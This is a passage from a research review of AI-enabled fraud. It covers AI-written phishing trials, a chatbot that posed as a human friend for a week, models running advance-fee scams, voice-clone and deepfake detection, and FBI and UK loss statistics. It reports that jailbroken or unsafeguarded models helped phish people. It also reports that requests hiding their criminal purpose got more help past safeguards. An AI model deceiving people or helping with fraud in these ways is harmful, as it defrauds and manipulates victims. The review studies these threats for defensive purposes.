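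More information about the recipient did not make the AI emails more effective. Among people with the longest profiles, 6.3% clicked, about half the rate among people with short or medium profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased more when given longer profiles, so the emails included fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, although they were not significantly less likely to click on generic emails.

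Staff in the trial had received a warning and training materials a week before the first emails, which probably lowered all the rates. The university also exempted the emails from its spam filter, which could have raised the rates, but when the researchers ran 3,949 emails through the filter, it flagged only one.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older people recruited through a seniors' community and a computer club in California. Each received one to three emails, 268 in total. Twelve people (11%) clicked. The rate per email was 4.5%, close to that of the generic emails at the German university. This low rate isn't evidence that older people are harder to fool than the students in the 2024 trial, because these emails were templates and the volunteers knew they were in a study about email. The trial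 also can't show whether AI made the emails more dangerous, because it included no human-written emails for comparison. Differences between the models are hard to interpret with so few clicks. Emails from Meta's models got eight of the twelve, out of 91 sent.

### Conversations that last for days

Many of the most expensive scams depend on a relationship, and testing AI on single emails reveals little about whether it can sustain one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes the week-long experiment that WIRED reported. It studies *romance baiting*, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending or courting a victim before proposing a fraudulent investment. The experiment imitates the low-level workers who, in the scam operations the researchers investigated, make contact and build trust before handing the victim to a senior specialist who gets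 the money.

Twenty-two participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were human, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each for seven days. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' tactics. The other was a program built on two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with added software that delayed its replies, inserted typing errors and kept a summary of earlier days. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scam playbooks, but limited the relationship to friendship.

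At the end of the week, participants rated the AI partner higher on overall trust than the human partner (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would be very unlikely if the two were equally trusted). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and was not statistically significant for reliability or for a scale of trust in online communication. Each partner then asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% complied when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

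Those percentages correspond to ten people and four people. Since every participant had both partners, the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test only if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI. The two partners also recommended different apps, a productivity tool and a puzzle game, so some participants may have preferred one of the apps. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, for reasons that Gressel and colleagues say were unrelated to the study.

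The larger problem is the human comparison group, which consisted of university employees who chatted as one of their work duties. Professional scammers have months of practice and, in many compounds, face violence if they miss their quotas. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that their human partners probably underperformed real scammers. Participants sent roughly 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as attentive and a good listener. Some of its advantage may therefore come from patience and availability rather than eloquence, though a criminal using a chatbot would benefit from those too. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot from early 2025 could pass as a friend for a week, but weak evidence that it was better at this than professional scammers.

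*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) used much newer models but no human victims. Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, had ten models play a seller who offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange, at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

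The 61% is weak evidence of how people would respond, because the instructions made every buyer want the furniture and accept the idea of a delivery fee. Squire studies whether models will run a scam at all, and they varied widely. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually kept up the conversation but agreed that the buyer could pay on delivery, which removes the scam. Five of the models showed almost no protective behavior. Only the guarded buyer, who wanted proof of the seller's identity, resisted often, paying in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The other three buyers paid in 87% to 92%. If human victims behaved similarly, insisting on a verifiable identity would protect them better than general caution, although some models invented the name or phone number the buyer wanted.

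### Cloned voices

Fraudsters who clone a voice need the listener to believe that the voice is real and that it belongs to the person it imitates. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested these two beliefs separately. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' commercial service, using two short recordings of each speaker, and played clips to 604 listeners recruited online.

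In the identity test, 304 listeners who did not know that some voices were synthetic heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they answered "same" about 80% of the time. The typical listener gave that answer 100% of the time for two real clips of one person but only 11% of the time for two different people with similar voices, so listeners could usually tell similar voices apart.

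In the other test, 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognized 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. That is better than guessing but too inaccurate to serve as a defense, because they called about a third of the real voices fake. If one call in a thousand used a cloned voice, only about 0.2% of the calls that such a listener judged fake would involve one.

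The clips lasted about five seconds on average, and listeners did better with longer and unscripted ones. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. But the listeners were concentrating on the voice, and a mother who has just heard that her son is in jail would not be. On the other hand, she knows her son's voice far better than the listeners knew a stranger's after one clip. We can't tell from the experiment which of these differences matters more.

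*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, tested synthetic voices on actual scam scripts. Its 22 participants listened to 16 short openings of scam calls, half read by people and half by ready-made synthetic voices that imitated nobody in particular. They correctly identified the speaker as human or AI 37.5% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably heard a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. However, only two people recorded the human clips, reading from scripts with every "um" written in, and most listeners labeled five of those eight clips as AI. The result may be due as much to those two readers as to the synthetic speech.

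*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that voice clones are not yet more convincing than real voices, although people can perceive AI-generated faces as more human than real ones. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic voices but did not make them better at telling these from real ones. This supports the earlier argument that nobody can fix people's habit of trusting a familiar voice.

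None of these listeners had to decide whether to send money. The experiments show that a cloned voice can remove one reason for doubt, but they don't measure how often that doubt would have kept someone from being defrauded.

### What chatbots tell would-be fraudsters

In a UK AI Security Institute study, Mai and colleagues tested how much useful help a criminal could get from a chatbot. They covered romance scams, the impersonation of a chief executive to make an employee transfer money, and identity theft. For each type of fraud, they imagined a lone criminal with few technical skills, a lone criminal with more, and an organized group. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote two requests in advance for each of the six stages of a fraud and sent them to 14 models in varying configurations. Another language model graded the 20,088 responses on two six-point scales.

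| Level | Actionability: can a criminal use the answer? | Information access: does it beat a web search? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no answer | Refusal or no answer |
| 2 | Generic information | About what a basic search would find |
| 3 | Tailored drafts that still need work | Better organized than a person's own research |
| 4 | Material ready for use | Detailed guidance, including how to solve problems |
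| 5 | A tool that works under human supervision | New insights or details that are hard to find |
| 6 | A tool that needs hardly any supervision | Predictions of future developments |

The overall shares given earlier, 88.5% of responses at level two or below and 5.6% at level four or above, are for actionability. For information access, they were 67.5% and 7.5%. The models were thus more likely to give a criminal useful information than to do the work. The grading seems reasonably reliable. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the grading model's agreement with human experts on actionability was 0.72, compared with 0.85 among the experts. On information access, it agreed with the experts about as much as they agreed with each other.

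Safeguards, a developer's measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, greatly affected how much help the models gave. The two models without refusals, both open-weight, reached level four or above on actionability 22.5% of the time, about four times the rate for the whole group. One of them, a small model with eight billion parameters, had the highest average score on that scale, 3.26. Larger and newer models did not consistently score higher. In this test, then, safeguards limited the criminal more than the models' abilities did. Models also gave more help when a request did not reveal its criminal purpose, by an average of 0.86 points on actionability and 1.2 on information access. The imagined criminal's technical skill made almost no difference.

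Mai and colleagues conclude that text models provide relatively little uplift for fraud unless someone makes a serious effort to get around the models' safeguards. Uplift means improvement over the tools a person would otherwise use, but the researchers did not measure what people could do with those tools. Their baseline was experts' judgment of what a web search would probably turn up. A direct measurement would give some people a chatbot and a search engine, give others only the search engine, and compare what they produced in the same time. The restriction to text also matters, because many reported uses of AI in fraud involve images, video or voices.

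### Why the results seem to conflict

AI emails could match those of human experts in 2024, yet most chatbot answers were useless to criminals in an evaluation published in 2026. These results are compatible because the phishing trials measured how persuasive a finished message was, while Mai and colleagues measured how much a criminal could learn or obtain by asking. A model can write friendly emails very well and still add little to what a fraudster already knows about running a fraud.

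The experiments also differ in who supplies the expertise. Heiding and colleagues and Czybik and colleagues designed the whole operation themselves, including the search for information, the choice of fake senders and the detailed instructions for each email. The models carried out one part of a plan made by people who understood phishing. Mai and colleagues imagined criminals who also wanted the model to help with the plan. The phishing trials are therefore a better guide to what AI does for competent fraudsters, and the Institute's evaluation is a better guide to what it does for novices. AI could help competent fraudsters a great deal without making many more people competent at fraud.

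The Institute's headline averages can also mislead because they combine all six stages and count every refusal, while a fraudster can ignore the refusals and keep the one answer that works. Only 5.6% of the 20,088 responses reached level four or above, but that is still more than 1,100 responses. How much they help a fraudster depends on which stage they belong to. Polished messages save time on something many fraudsters could already do, but a few responses that get novices past a step where they usually fail could matter more than all the rest.

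Safeguards work least well where AI was most useful in the phishing trials. When requests were openly criminal, the models in the Institute's evaluation refused almost all questions about identity theft, which were more technical, but gave slightly more help with impersonating executives and romance scams. Heiding and colleagues point out that a good phishing email can differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A model that refused to write any such email would be useless to honest marketers and recruiters.

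### Results that newer models may have overtaken

The ranking of AI and human writers at the German university is probably out of date for anyone willing to use a leading commercial model. Czybik and colleagues used models of three to 14 billion parameters that run on a single graphics card, because they assumed a criminal would avoid leaving traces with an AI company. In a small side test, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The human score of 24.2% came from one expert spending seven minutes per email, so there is no reason to treat it as an upper bound on what better models might achieve, as Czybik and colleagues do.

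The figures on voices are also becoming outdated. Barrington and colleagues made their clones with a service available in 2024, and listeners probably recognize a smaller share of clones now. The claim that people can reliably hear the difference between real and cloned voices would need new evidence before anyone relied on it.

It is less certain in which direction newer models would change the results of the Institute's evaluation, whose newest models date from late 2025. Very few responses reached level five or six, which Mai and colleagues attribute to the models' inability to carry out such tasks autonomously. That explanation looks dated now that Squire has had models conduct a scam from the first message to the payment. But Squire did not repeat the Institute's test, and better models could score lower on it if their developers also improved the safeguards. The refusals by Grok 4.7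 and the concessions by Claude Opus 5.5 show that a capable model will not necessarily comply.

The romance-baiting experiment compared chatbots with university employees rather than professional scammers. Repeating it with newer, better chatbots would probably widen their lead over the employees, but would still not show how they compare with professionals.

### From a click to a loss

All the phishing trials stopped at the click, which comes near the start of a real fraud. The victim still has to enter a password or agree to a payment, and the bank has to release the money. The effect on clicks may not carry over to these later steps. Suppose that 4% of people click on a generic email and a quarter of them go on to pay, while 10% click on a personalized one but only a tenth of them pay. In both cases, 1% of recipients are defrauded. Herley described this problem, in which a more believable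 approach attracts people who later back out. Clicks could also understate the benefit to the fraudster, if personal details made victims more trusting at every later step. No trial here followed people far enough to find out.

Ethics committees limit these experiments for good reasons. Researchers cannot rob their participants, and most cannot threaten them or court them for months. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) only asked people how suspicious AI-written emails looked, because sending the emails to their intended targets raised serious ethical concerns. Such limits probably make the experiments understate what a determined criminal could do. He can test several approaches on a small group, then use the most successful one on thousands of people.

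The missing defenses, by contrast, tend to make these experiments overstate fraudsters' success. No bank checked the name on a receiving account or held a payment for review, and no recipient had an AI tool that warned of a possible scam. The trials therefore measure how much AI helps attackers when it gives defenders no help. One of the volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired physician, told Heiding and Lermen that he had also fallen for a real phishing scam recently, but his bank had declined the transaction.

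## Tests of tools that detect fakes and scams

Researchers have tested defenders' tools separately, usually by running a detector on a large collection of real and fake recordings, images or messages and counting its mistakes. A bank needs these error rates to judge whether it can act on an alert. The rates are less useful for forecasting because a detector's results depend heavily on which fakes the researchers collected.

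### How to score a detector

A synthetic-speech detector is trained on recordings that people have labeled as real or fake. Training adjusts the detector until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The detector then gives each new recording a single score for how suspicious it is, but that score may not reflect the voice itself. For example, if the real recordings in the training data had more background hiss than the fakes, the detector may rely on the hiss.

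A standard laboratory test is ASVspoof 5, the fifth in a series of academic challenges. According to *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026), its training set contains 18,797 real recordings and 163,560 fake ones, from 400 speakers and eight synthesis methods. The test set contains 680,774 recordings, about 80% of them fake, from 737 speakers and 16 synthesis methods that do not appear in the training set. This makes the task harder, as *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) notes, because a detector cannot pass by recognizing voices or methods from its training.

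Researchers usually report one of two measures of a detector's accuracy. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of real recordings it wrongly flags. The *area under the curve* (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen real recording. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Perfect separation gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

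A detector can have a high AUC and still make many mistakes. For example, suppose three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three real recordings score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.45 misses one fake in three and flags one real recording in three, so the equal error rate is 33%. But the fake scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a fake and a real recording, so the AUC is 0.89.

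Neither measure depends on how common fakes are, and a bank can't use either one to decide where to set its threshold. A threshold that worked on test recordings may be wrong for the bank's own callers. *ASVspoof 5* (2024), the challenge organizers' paper, notes that researchers had ignored calibration, although it is essential for practical use.

### From laboratory recordings to the internet

Laboratory scores have become very good. In 2024, the organizers found that the best detectors of recent years did relatively poorly on ASVspoof 5. By November 2026, a public leaderboard gave four commercial detectors equal error rates of 0.38% to 0.79%, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a detection company's paper. (The leaderboard does not document which part of the test set it uses, so these figures are only indicative.)

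Detectors have done much worse on fakes from the internet. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on media that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake. Most of it came from TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit site where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could upload suspicious items. The collection includes 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. The table gives the AUC of six freely available detectors on the tests their developers had used, and on the new collection before and after further training on 60% of it.

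| Detector | Developers' own tests | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST (audio) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 (audio) | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3 (audio) | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GenConViT (video) | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| FTCN (video) | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Styleflow (video) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

Chandra and colleagues report average drops in AUC of 48% for audio, 45% for images and 50% for video, although their figures for the three video detectors imply about 41%. Because guessing scores an AUC of 0.5, the 48% drop means the audio detectors lost nearly all their ability to tell real from fake.

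Further training restored most of the audio detectors' performance, so they had mainly lacked the right examples. The training and test items came from the same sources in the same year, so the detectors might not do as well on the next year's fakes. Commercial detectors, which did not get this training, did better. The best audio detector had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 89% of items correctly, and the best video detector classified 78% correctly.

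People tended to upload items they could not judge for themselves, which makes the collection a harder test than ordinary media would be. The audio results are biased in the other direction, in favor of commercial detectors. When no original source settled whether a recording was real, the researchers labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also classified it as fake. A fake that fooled those detectors could therefore be mislabeled or dropped from the test.

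Some detectors have improved since. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.915 on the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images, about level with the best commercial detector in the original test. But this result comes from testing a 2026 detector on 2024 fakes, and fraudsters can use newer generators. For video, *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) found that detectors with AUCs above 0.9 on some collections did poorly on others. Detectors specialized for faces did much worse on general video, and those that excelled on general video scored only about 0.5 on faces.

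### Why detectors fail outside the laboratory

One cause is that some fakes come from generators whose output was not in the detector's training data. On videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora, two of the detectors in the table were 21.3% less accurate than on other videos. Further training that included other videos of this type cut the gap to 5.4%. Test collections also go out of date. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that neither Deepfake-Eval-2024 nor the older audio benchmarks it examined include speech from the newer generators Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS.

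Even in the laboratory, results vary widely between synthesis methods. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes an academic detector with an equal error rate of 3.60% overall on ASVspoof 5, ranging from 0.48% on the easiest method to 7.74% on the hardest. The average is too optimistic for a bank, because a fraudster who discovers that one generator gets through will keep using it.

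Phone lines and internet calls compress speech, which removes detail that a detector might need. Traditional phone lines carry almost nothing above 4 kHz. In the same academic test, the equal error rate ranged from 2.88% to 4.48% across types of compression, so compression mattered less than the method of synthesis. However, that test may understate the problem. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that *neural codecs*, which compress speech with a neural network and then reconstruct it at the other end, degraded detection more than conventional compression did. The most fragile detectors had been trained on real speech that was passed through such a codec and labeled as fake. They had learned to look for traces of the codec, which are a poor sign of fraud if honest callers' phones leave them too.

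Even after further training, the audio detectors in Chandra and colleagues' test were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English, 8% less accurate with background noise and 18% less accurate with background music. Music, which a fraudster can add in seconds, mostly caused them to miss fakes.

### What a detector would do on a bank's phone line

Suppose a bank takes 20,000 calls a day, of which 20 come from fraudsters using voice clones and 19,980 are genuine. The table applies four published results to these invented numbers.

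| Detector and test | Clones detected | Real voices flagged | Frauds caught | Customers wrongly flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best commercial score on the ASVspoof 5 leaderboard | 99.6% | 0.4% | 19.9 | 76 | 21% |
| Academic detector, ASVspoof 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 19.3 | 719 | 2.6% |
| Best commercial audio detector, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 84% | about 6.6% | 16.8 | about 1,300 | 1.3% |
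| P3 after further training, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 81.8% | 12.2% | 16.4 | 2,438 | 0.7% |

(The first two rows assume that the bank sets its threshold exactly at the equal error rate. Chandra and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for the commercial detector, but its other results imply about 6.6%.)

The detectors in the first and last rows differ by only three or four in the number of frauds they catch each day, but the last one flags over 2,300 more honest customers. Whether it is usable depends on what the bank does with an alert. If the bank asks each flagged caller one more security question, which takes a minute, the false alarms take up about 41 staff hours a day. That could be worthwhile if a successful impostor typically steals thousands of pounds. If the bank instead locks every flagged account, it shuts out 12% of its honest callers each day.

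P3's error rates are for four-second clips of online audio, and a three-minute phone call contains 45 clips of that length. The extra speech should help, but only if the bank combines the clips' scores sensibly. If it flagged a caller whenever a single clip looked suspicious, and errors on different clips were independent, it would flag more than 99% of genuine callers. Averaging the scores would avoid this, although a bad line would still distort all 45 clips in the same way.

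People cannot replace the detectors. The listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment did worse than every result in the table, though they heard different recordings. Even a perfect detector of synthetic voices would let through an impostor who spoke in his own voice and had the right passwords. It would also flag a customer who uses a speech synthesizer because she cannot talk.

### Language models as scam detectors

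A scam message is harmful whether or not AI wrote it, so some defensive tools examine what a message asks for instead of how it was written. Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, tested nine language models on this task. They collected 2,742 messages: 1,270 from a Reddit forum where people ask whether something is a scam, 615 from image searches, and 857 from online workers. Human annotators labeled 1,295 as scams, 645 as clean and 802 as uncertain, meaning even an expert could not decide without more information, such as the sender's address. The scams included 279 messages from the online workers, although the researchers had asked them for legitimate ones.

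The models had to choose among the same three labels. The table compares some of the models under a simple instruction and under one that also listed common signs of a scam, such as urgency and unusual forms of payment.

| Model | Instruction | Scams labeled scam | Clean messages labeled clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o1 | Simple | 92% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 4o1 | With warning signs | 93% | 55% |
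| Llama 3.1 70B | Simple | 92% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | With warning signs | 87% | 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | Simple | 98.5% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | With warning signs | 82% | 65% |

The small Llama 3 8B model had the highest detection rate in the table because it called nearly everything a scam. Giving the model the list of warning signs made it much more useful, although it then missed more scams. Topcuoglu and colleagues rank ChatGPT 4o1 first overall, but a company worried about annoying its customers with false alarms might prefer the larger Llama model with the list. Extra information did not always help. Adding safety ratings for the web addresses in each message cut the share of scams that ChatGPT 4 Turbo detected from 83% to 11%.

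ChatGPT 4o1 failed to recognize 42% of clean messages as clean. It labeled some of these "uncertain" rather than "scam", and the paper does not give a plain false-alarm rate. Someone who receives 20 genuine messages a day might see about eight marked "uncertain" or "scam", which is too many for a warning that people are supposed to take seriously. More than half of the clean messages came from the online workers rather than from people who were already suspicious, so unusually difficult cases are unlikely to explain the whole problem.

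Detection also varied by type of scam. ChatGPT 4o1 correctly identified 927 of the 1,026 messages that the annotators had assigned to a type.

| Type of scam | Messages | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 121 | 99% |
| Invoice | 84 | 99% |
| Technical support | 39 | 97% |
| Job offer | 188 | 95% |
| Romance | 15 | 93% |
| Investment | 64 | 91% |
| Phishing | 133 | 88% |
| Online shop | 92 | 73% |

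Topcuoglu and colleagues suggest that fake shops and phishing may be harder to detect because the evidence is often on a web page that the model cannot open. The romance scam figure is based on only 15 messages, and on screenshots rather than full conversations. A model that recognizes a new online partner's request for money as a scam may not flag the friendly messages sent weeks earlier.

Topcuoglu and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with older software by training BERT, a small language model from 2018 that classifies text but does not write it. BERT labeled 59% of the messages in their test set correctly, close to the 61% that Llama achieved on the full collection with the simple instruction. When a security company then ran both models on 59,991 of its own messages, BERT's accuracy fell to 39%, while Llama's stayed at 60%. This is good evidence that a generative model handles unfamiliar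 scams better, but weaker evidence that such a company needs one, because BERT was trained on at most 1,200 examples and a company with 60,000 labeled messages could train it on many more.

All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones would probably score higher. But without the missing information, they could do little about the 802 uncertain messages. A bank or email provider can often supply some of that information because it knows who owns the receiving account or who sent the message.

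### Warnings for people and for AI assistants

*FraudShield* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to find suspicious words in a message and link them to one of four tactics: urgency, suspicious information, requests for sensitive data, or claims of credibility. The tool can show the result to a person or pass it to an AI assistant. Without the tool, GPT-4o-mini recognized 71% of fraudulent messages when users asked it for advice, but only 4% of fake job advertisements. With it, these rates rose to 93% and 76%.

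There is much less evidence on false alarms. Xu and colleagues checked that the tool did not lower the assistants' scores on ordinary exam questions, but these rarely look like scams, while genuine job advertisements can closely resemble fake ones. Even so, before the researchers filtered out weak signs, the tool led an assistant to treat a 1786 petition by Leeds wool workers in one exam question as a possible scam, partly because of its urgent tone.

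They also tested the tool on people. Using 200 questionnaires, they randomly assigned participants to see a fraudulent text with or without highlighted words. With highlighting, 97% said it was a scam, compared with 76% without, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the participants saw a genuine message, so the highlighting may have made them more suspicious of any message. The questionnaire also asked directly whether the text was a scam, a question real victims often don't ask themselves until too late. A test that also highlighted words in genuine messages would show whether the tool improves people's judgment or only makes them say "scam" more often.

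### AI that talks to scammers

Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, tested for five months a system that used a language model to coax account details out of scammers by email. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that had sent scams, posing as one of ten invented people. ChatGPT drafted the messages, and a human operator approved each one before it went out.

| Stage | Scammers | Share of those contacted |
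|---|---|---|
| Contacted | 2,638 | 100% |
| Replied | 1,285 | 48.7% |
| Revealed an account | 466 | 17.7% |

About half of the addresses that never replied were already inactive. By these counts, 36% of the scammers who replied revealed an account, although Siadati and colleagues give 31.7%. Elsewhere they count 509 successes in 1,599 conversations, which is close to their percentage but does not match their other totals. In half of the successful conversations, the account details arrived within eight messages and 3.3 days.

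For the first 120 days, the operators could not edit the drafts, and 17.8% of the scammers contacted revealed an account. In the last 34 days, when operators could edit, the rate was 17.3%. Editing therefore seems to have added little, which matters for cost because a system that needs no editing can hold many more conversations. Successes came sooner in the second period, after 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but this may be partly because slow conversations had less time to succeed before the data ended.

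This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test, since the scammers were real and had an incentive to spot the deception. In an earlier controlled test that Siadati and colleagues cite, language models obtained the target information 50% to 68% of the time, but the target was a shipping address rather than a bank account. The evaluation with real scammers measures disclosures, about three a day, rather than frozen accounts or prevented losses. The defenders passed the details on to banks and authorities, but a disclosure prevented little loss if the scammer had already abandoned the account or could replace it the same day.

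The scammers in such conversations may increasingly be chatbots too. The formal model by Satyam and colleagues covers this case, with costs partly calibrated to the email system's results. In each conversation, the scammer does not know whether it faces a victim or a decoy. It starts from the true share of decoys in the population and revises its belief after every reply by Bayes' rule:

new belief = P(reply | victim) × p / [P(reply | victim) × p + P(reply | decoy) × (1 − p)],

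where p is its current probability that the other party is a victim. For instance, if the scammer is 70% confident and gets a reply that is twice as likely to come from a decoy, its confidence falls to 54%. It then decides whether to continue, probe or give up. A payment is worth 100 points to the scammer, each exchange with a decoy costs it 5, and giving up costs 20. The defender gets 150 points for account details.

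Under these assumptions, scamming becomes unprofitable once decoys make up 55% to 60% of the people a scammer talks to. If 10,000 real people engaged with a scam, defenders would need roughly 12,000 to 15,000 decoys to reach that share. Defenders collect the most account details at a lower share, about 45%, because scammers who expect more decoys than that give up too early. Satyam and colleagues warn that these thresholds are properties of the model and should not be read as forecasts.

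The model's finding that an arms race favors defenders also needs qualifying. When scammers get better at spotting decoys and decoys get better at imitating victims, the share of decoy conversations that reveal an account rises from 22.9% to 36.7%, but the scammer's average payoff per conversation also rises, from 14.8 to 18.4 points. The defenders' advantage comes from using up the scammer's accounts, which run out before the defender's email identities in every simulated campaign. This is unsurprising because the model gives the scammer 50 accounts and the defender 1,000 identities, and neither side can get more, whereas real scammers can buy new accounts.

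## Official complaint and bank loss figures

Tests of detectors and decoys are weak evidence of how much money people lose to fraud. The main evidence comes from police complaints and bank records, and the FBI and UK Finance publish the two most detailed collections. The FBI publishes the losses in complaints that mention AI, but not the value of the fraud that banks stopped. UK Finance publishes both the lost and the stopped money for unauthorized fraud in Britain, but it has no category for AI.

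### Complaints that mention AI

Americans can report online crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first edition with a count of AI-related complaints. It lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of 1,008,597 total complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. The table gives AI's share for some of the main types of crime.

| Type of crime | AI-tagged complaints | Share of complaints | AI-tagged losses | Share of losses |
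|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence or romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6m | 3.5% |
| Phishing or spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3m | 4.3% |

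Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in AI-tagged complaints. It explains why the average AI-tagged complaint involves a loss of about $40,000, twice the average for all complaints. Without investment fraud, the averages are much closer, at about $14,500 for AI-tagged complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

In *business email compromise*, a criminal takes over or imitates a business contact's account, usually to redirect a payment. Fraud using a fake video call or the cloned voice of a chief executive would often fall into this category. AI-tagged losses were 1% of the category's $3.0 billion, but they came from so few cases that one more theft as large as the one at Arup would have nearly doubled the AI-tagged total.

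The romance category also includes "distress" scams, in which a caller fakes a family emergency, possibly using a cloned voice. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them, about one dollar in every 4,000 of all losses reported to the FBI. It is unclear whether this figure covers all distress scams or only those whose victims mentioned AI.

### How a complaint gets the AI tag

A complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. The tag therefore depends on what victims write, and nobody has to establish that the criminal used AI.

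Victims who never noticed AI will not mention it, as the FBI acknowledges for investment scams. Phishing is probably an even clearer case. Language models can write phishing emails for a few cents each, yet only 0.4% of phishing complaints mention AI, presumably because readers can seldom tell whether AI wrote an email. People aged 60 and over mention AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with an average of 2.2%, perhaps because they encounter it less or recognize it less.

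The tag can also include too much. A victim who put money into a sham fund that promised "AI trading" might mention AI even if the scammers typed every message by hand. This could inflate the investment figure in particular, but the FBI publishes no breakdown showing by how much. Some victims will also suspect AI where there was none. When scammers did use AI, the whole loss counts, even if they used it only to make a profile picture or would have taken most of the money without it.

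The FBI's tables of AI-tagged complaints by type also fall short of the totals. They cover only 13,496 complaints and $799 million, which leaves 8,868 complaints and $95 million without a listed type. This is odd because, under the FBI's definitions, the tag becomes available only after someone has selected a type. One table lists 7,623 AI-tagged complaints involving cryptocurrency, while another lists 8,712. The shares by type are therefore approximate, and some are probably too low.

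The FBI did not record the AI tag before 2025, so there is no trend to measure yet. Total reported losses rose by 26% that year, or about $4.3 billion. The $893 million in AI-tagged losses equals about a fifth of that increase, but nobody knows how much of that sum was new. The 2026 figure will also be hard to interpret. If the share of victims who recognize AI rose from 10% to 20%, the tagged total would double without any change in what criminals did.

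### Unauthorized fraud in Britain

Losses to unauthorized fraud in Britain fell by 5% in 2025, from £744.2 million to £703.4 million, according to UK Finance. Banks and card companies prevented another £1.68 billion, 11% more than the year before and about 70p of every £1 attempted. Adding the lost and prevented money gives the total amount attempted, so researchers can separate a change in attempts from a change in defenses.

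| Channel | Attempted, 2024 | Attempted, 2025 | Interception rate, 2024 | Interception rate, 2025 | Loss, 2024 | Loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | £1,783m | £1,928m | 66.8% | 69.1% | £592.5m | £594.9m |
| Remote banking | £409m | £345m | 64.9% | 69.7% | £143.5m | £104.4m |
| Paper checks | £62m | £112m | 86.9% | 96.3% | £8.1m | £4.1m |
| Total | £2,254m | £2,384m | 67.0% | 70.5% | £744.2m | £703.4m |

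Fraudsters tried to take 5.8% more in 2025 than in 2024. At the 2024 interception rate, this would have raised losses by about £40 million. But the share of attempted fraud that succeeded fell from 33.0% to 29.5%, which lowered losses by about £80 million. Calculating the two changes in the opposite order shifts these amounts by only about £5 million. By this measure, defenders gained on attackers in 2025.

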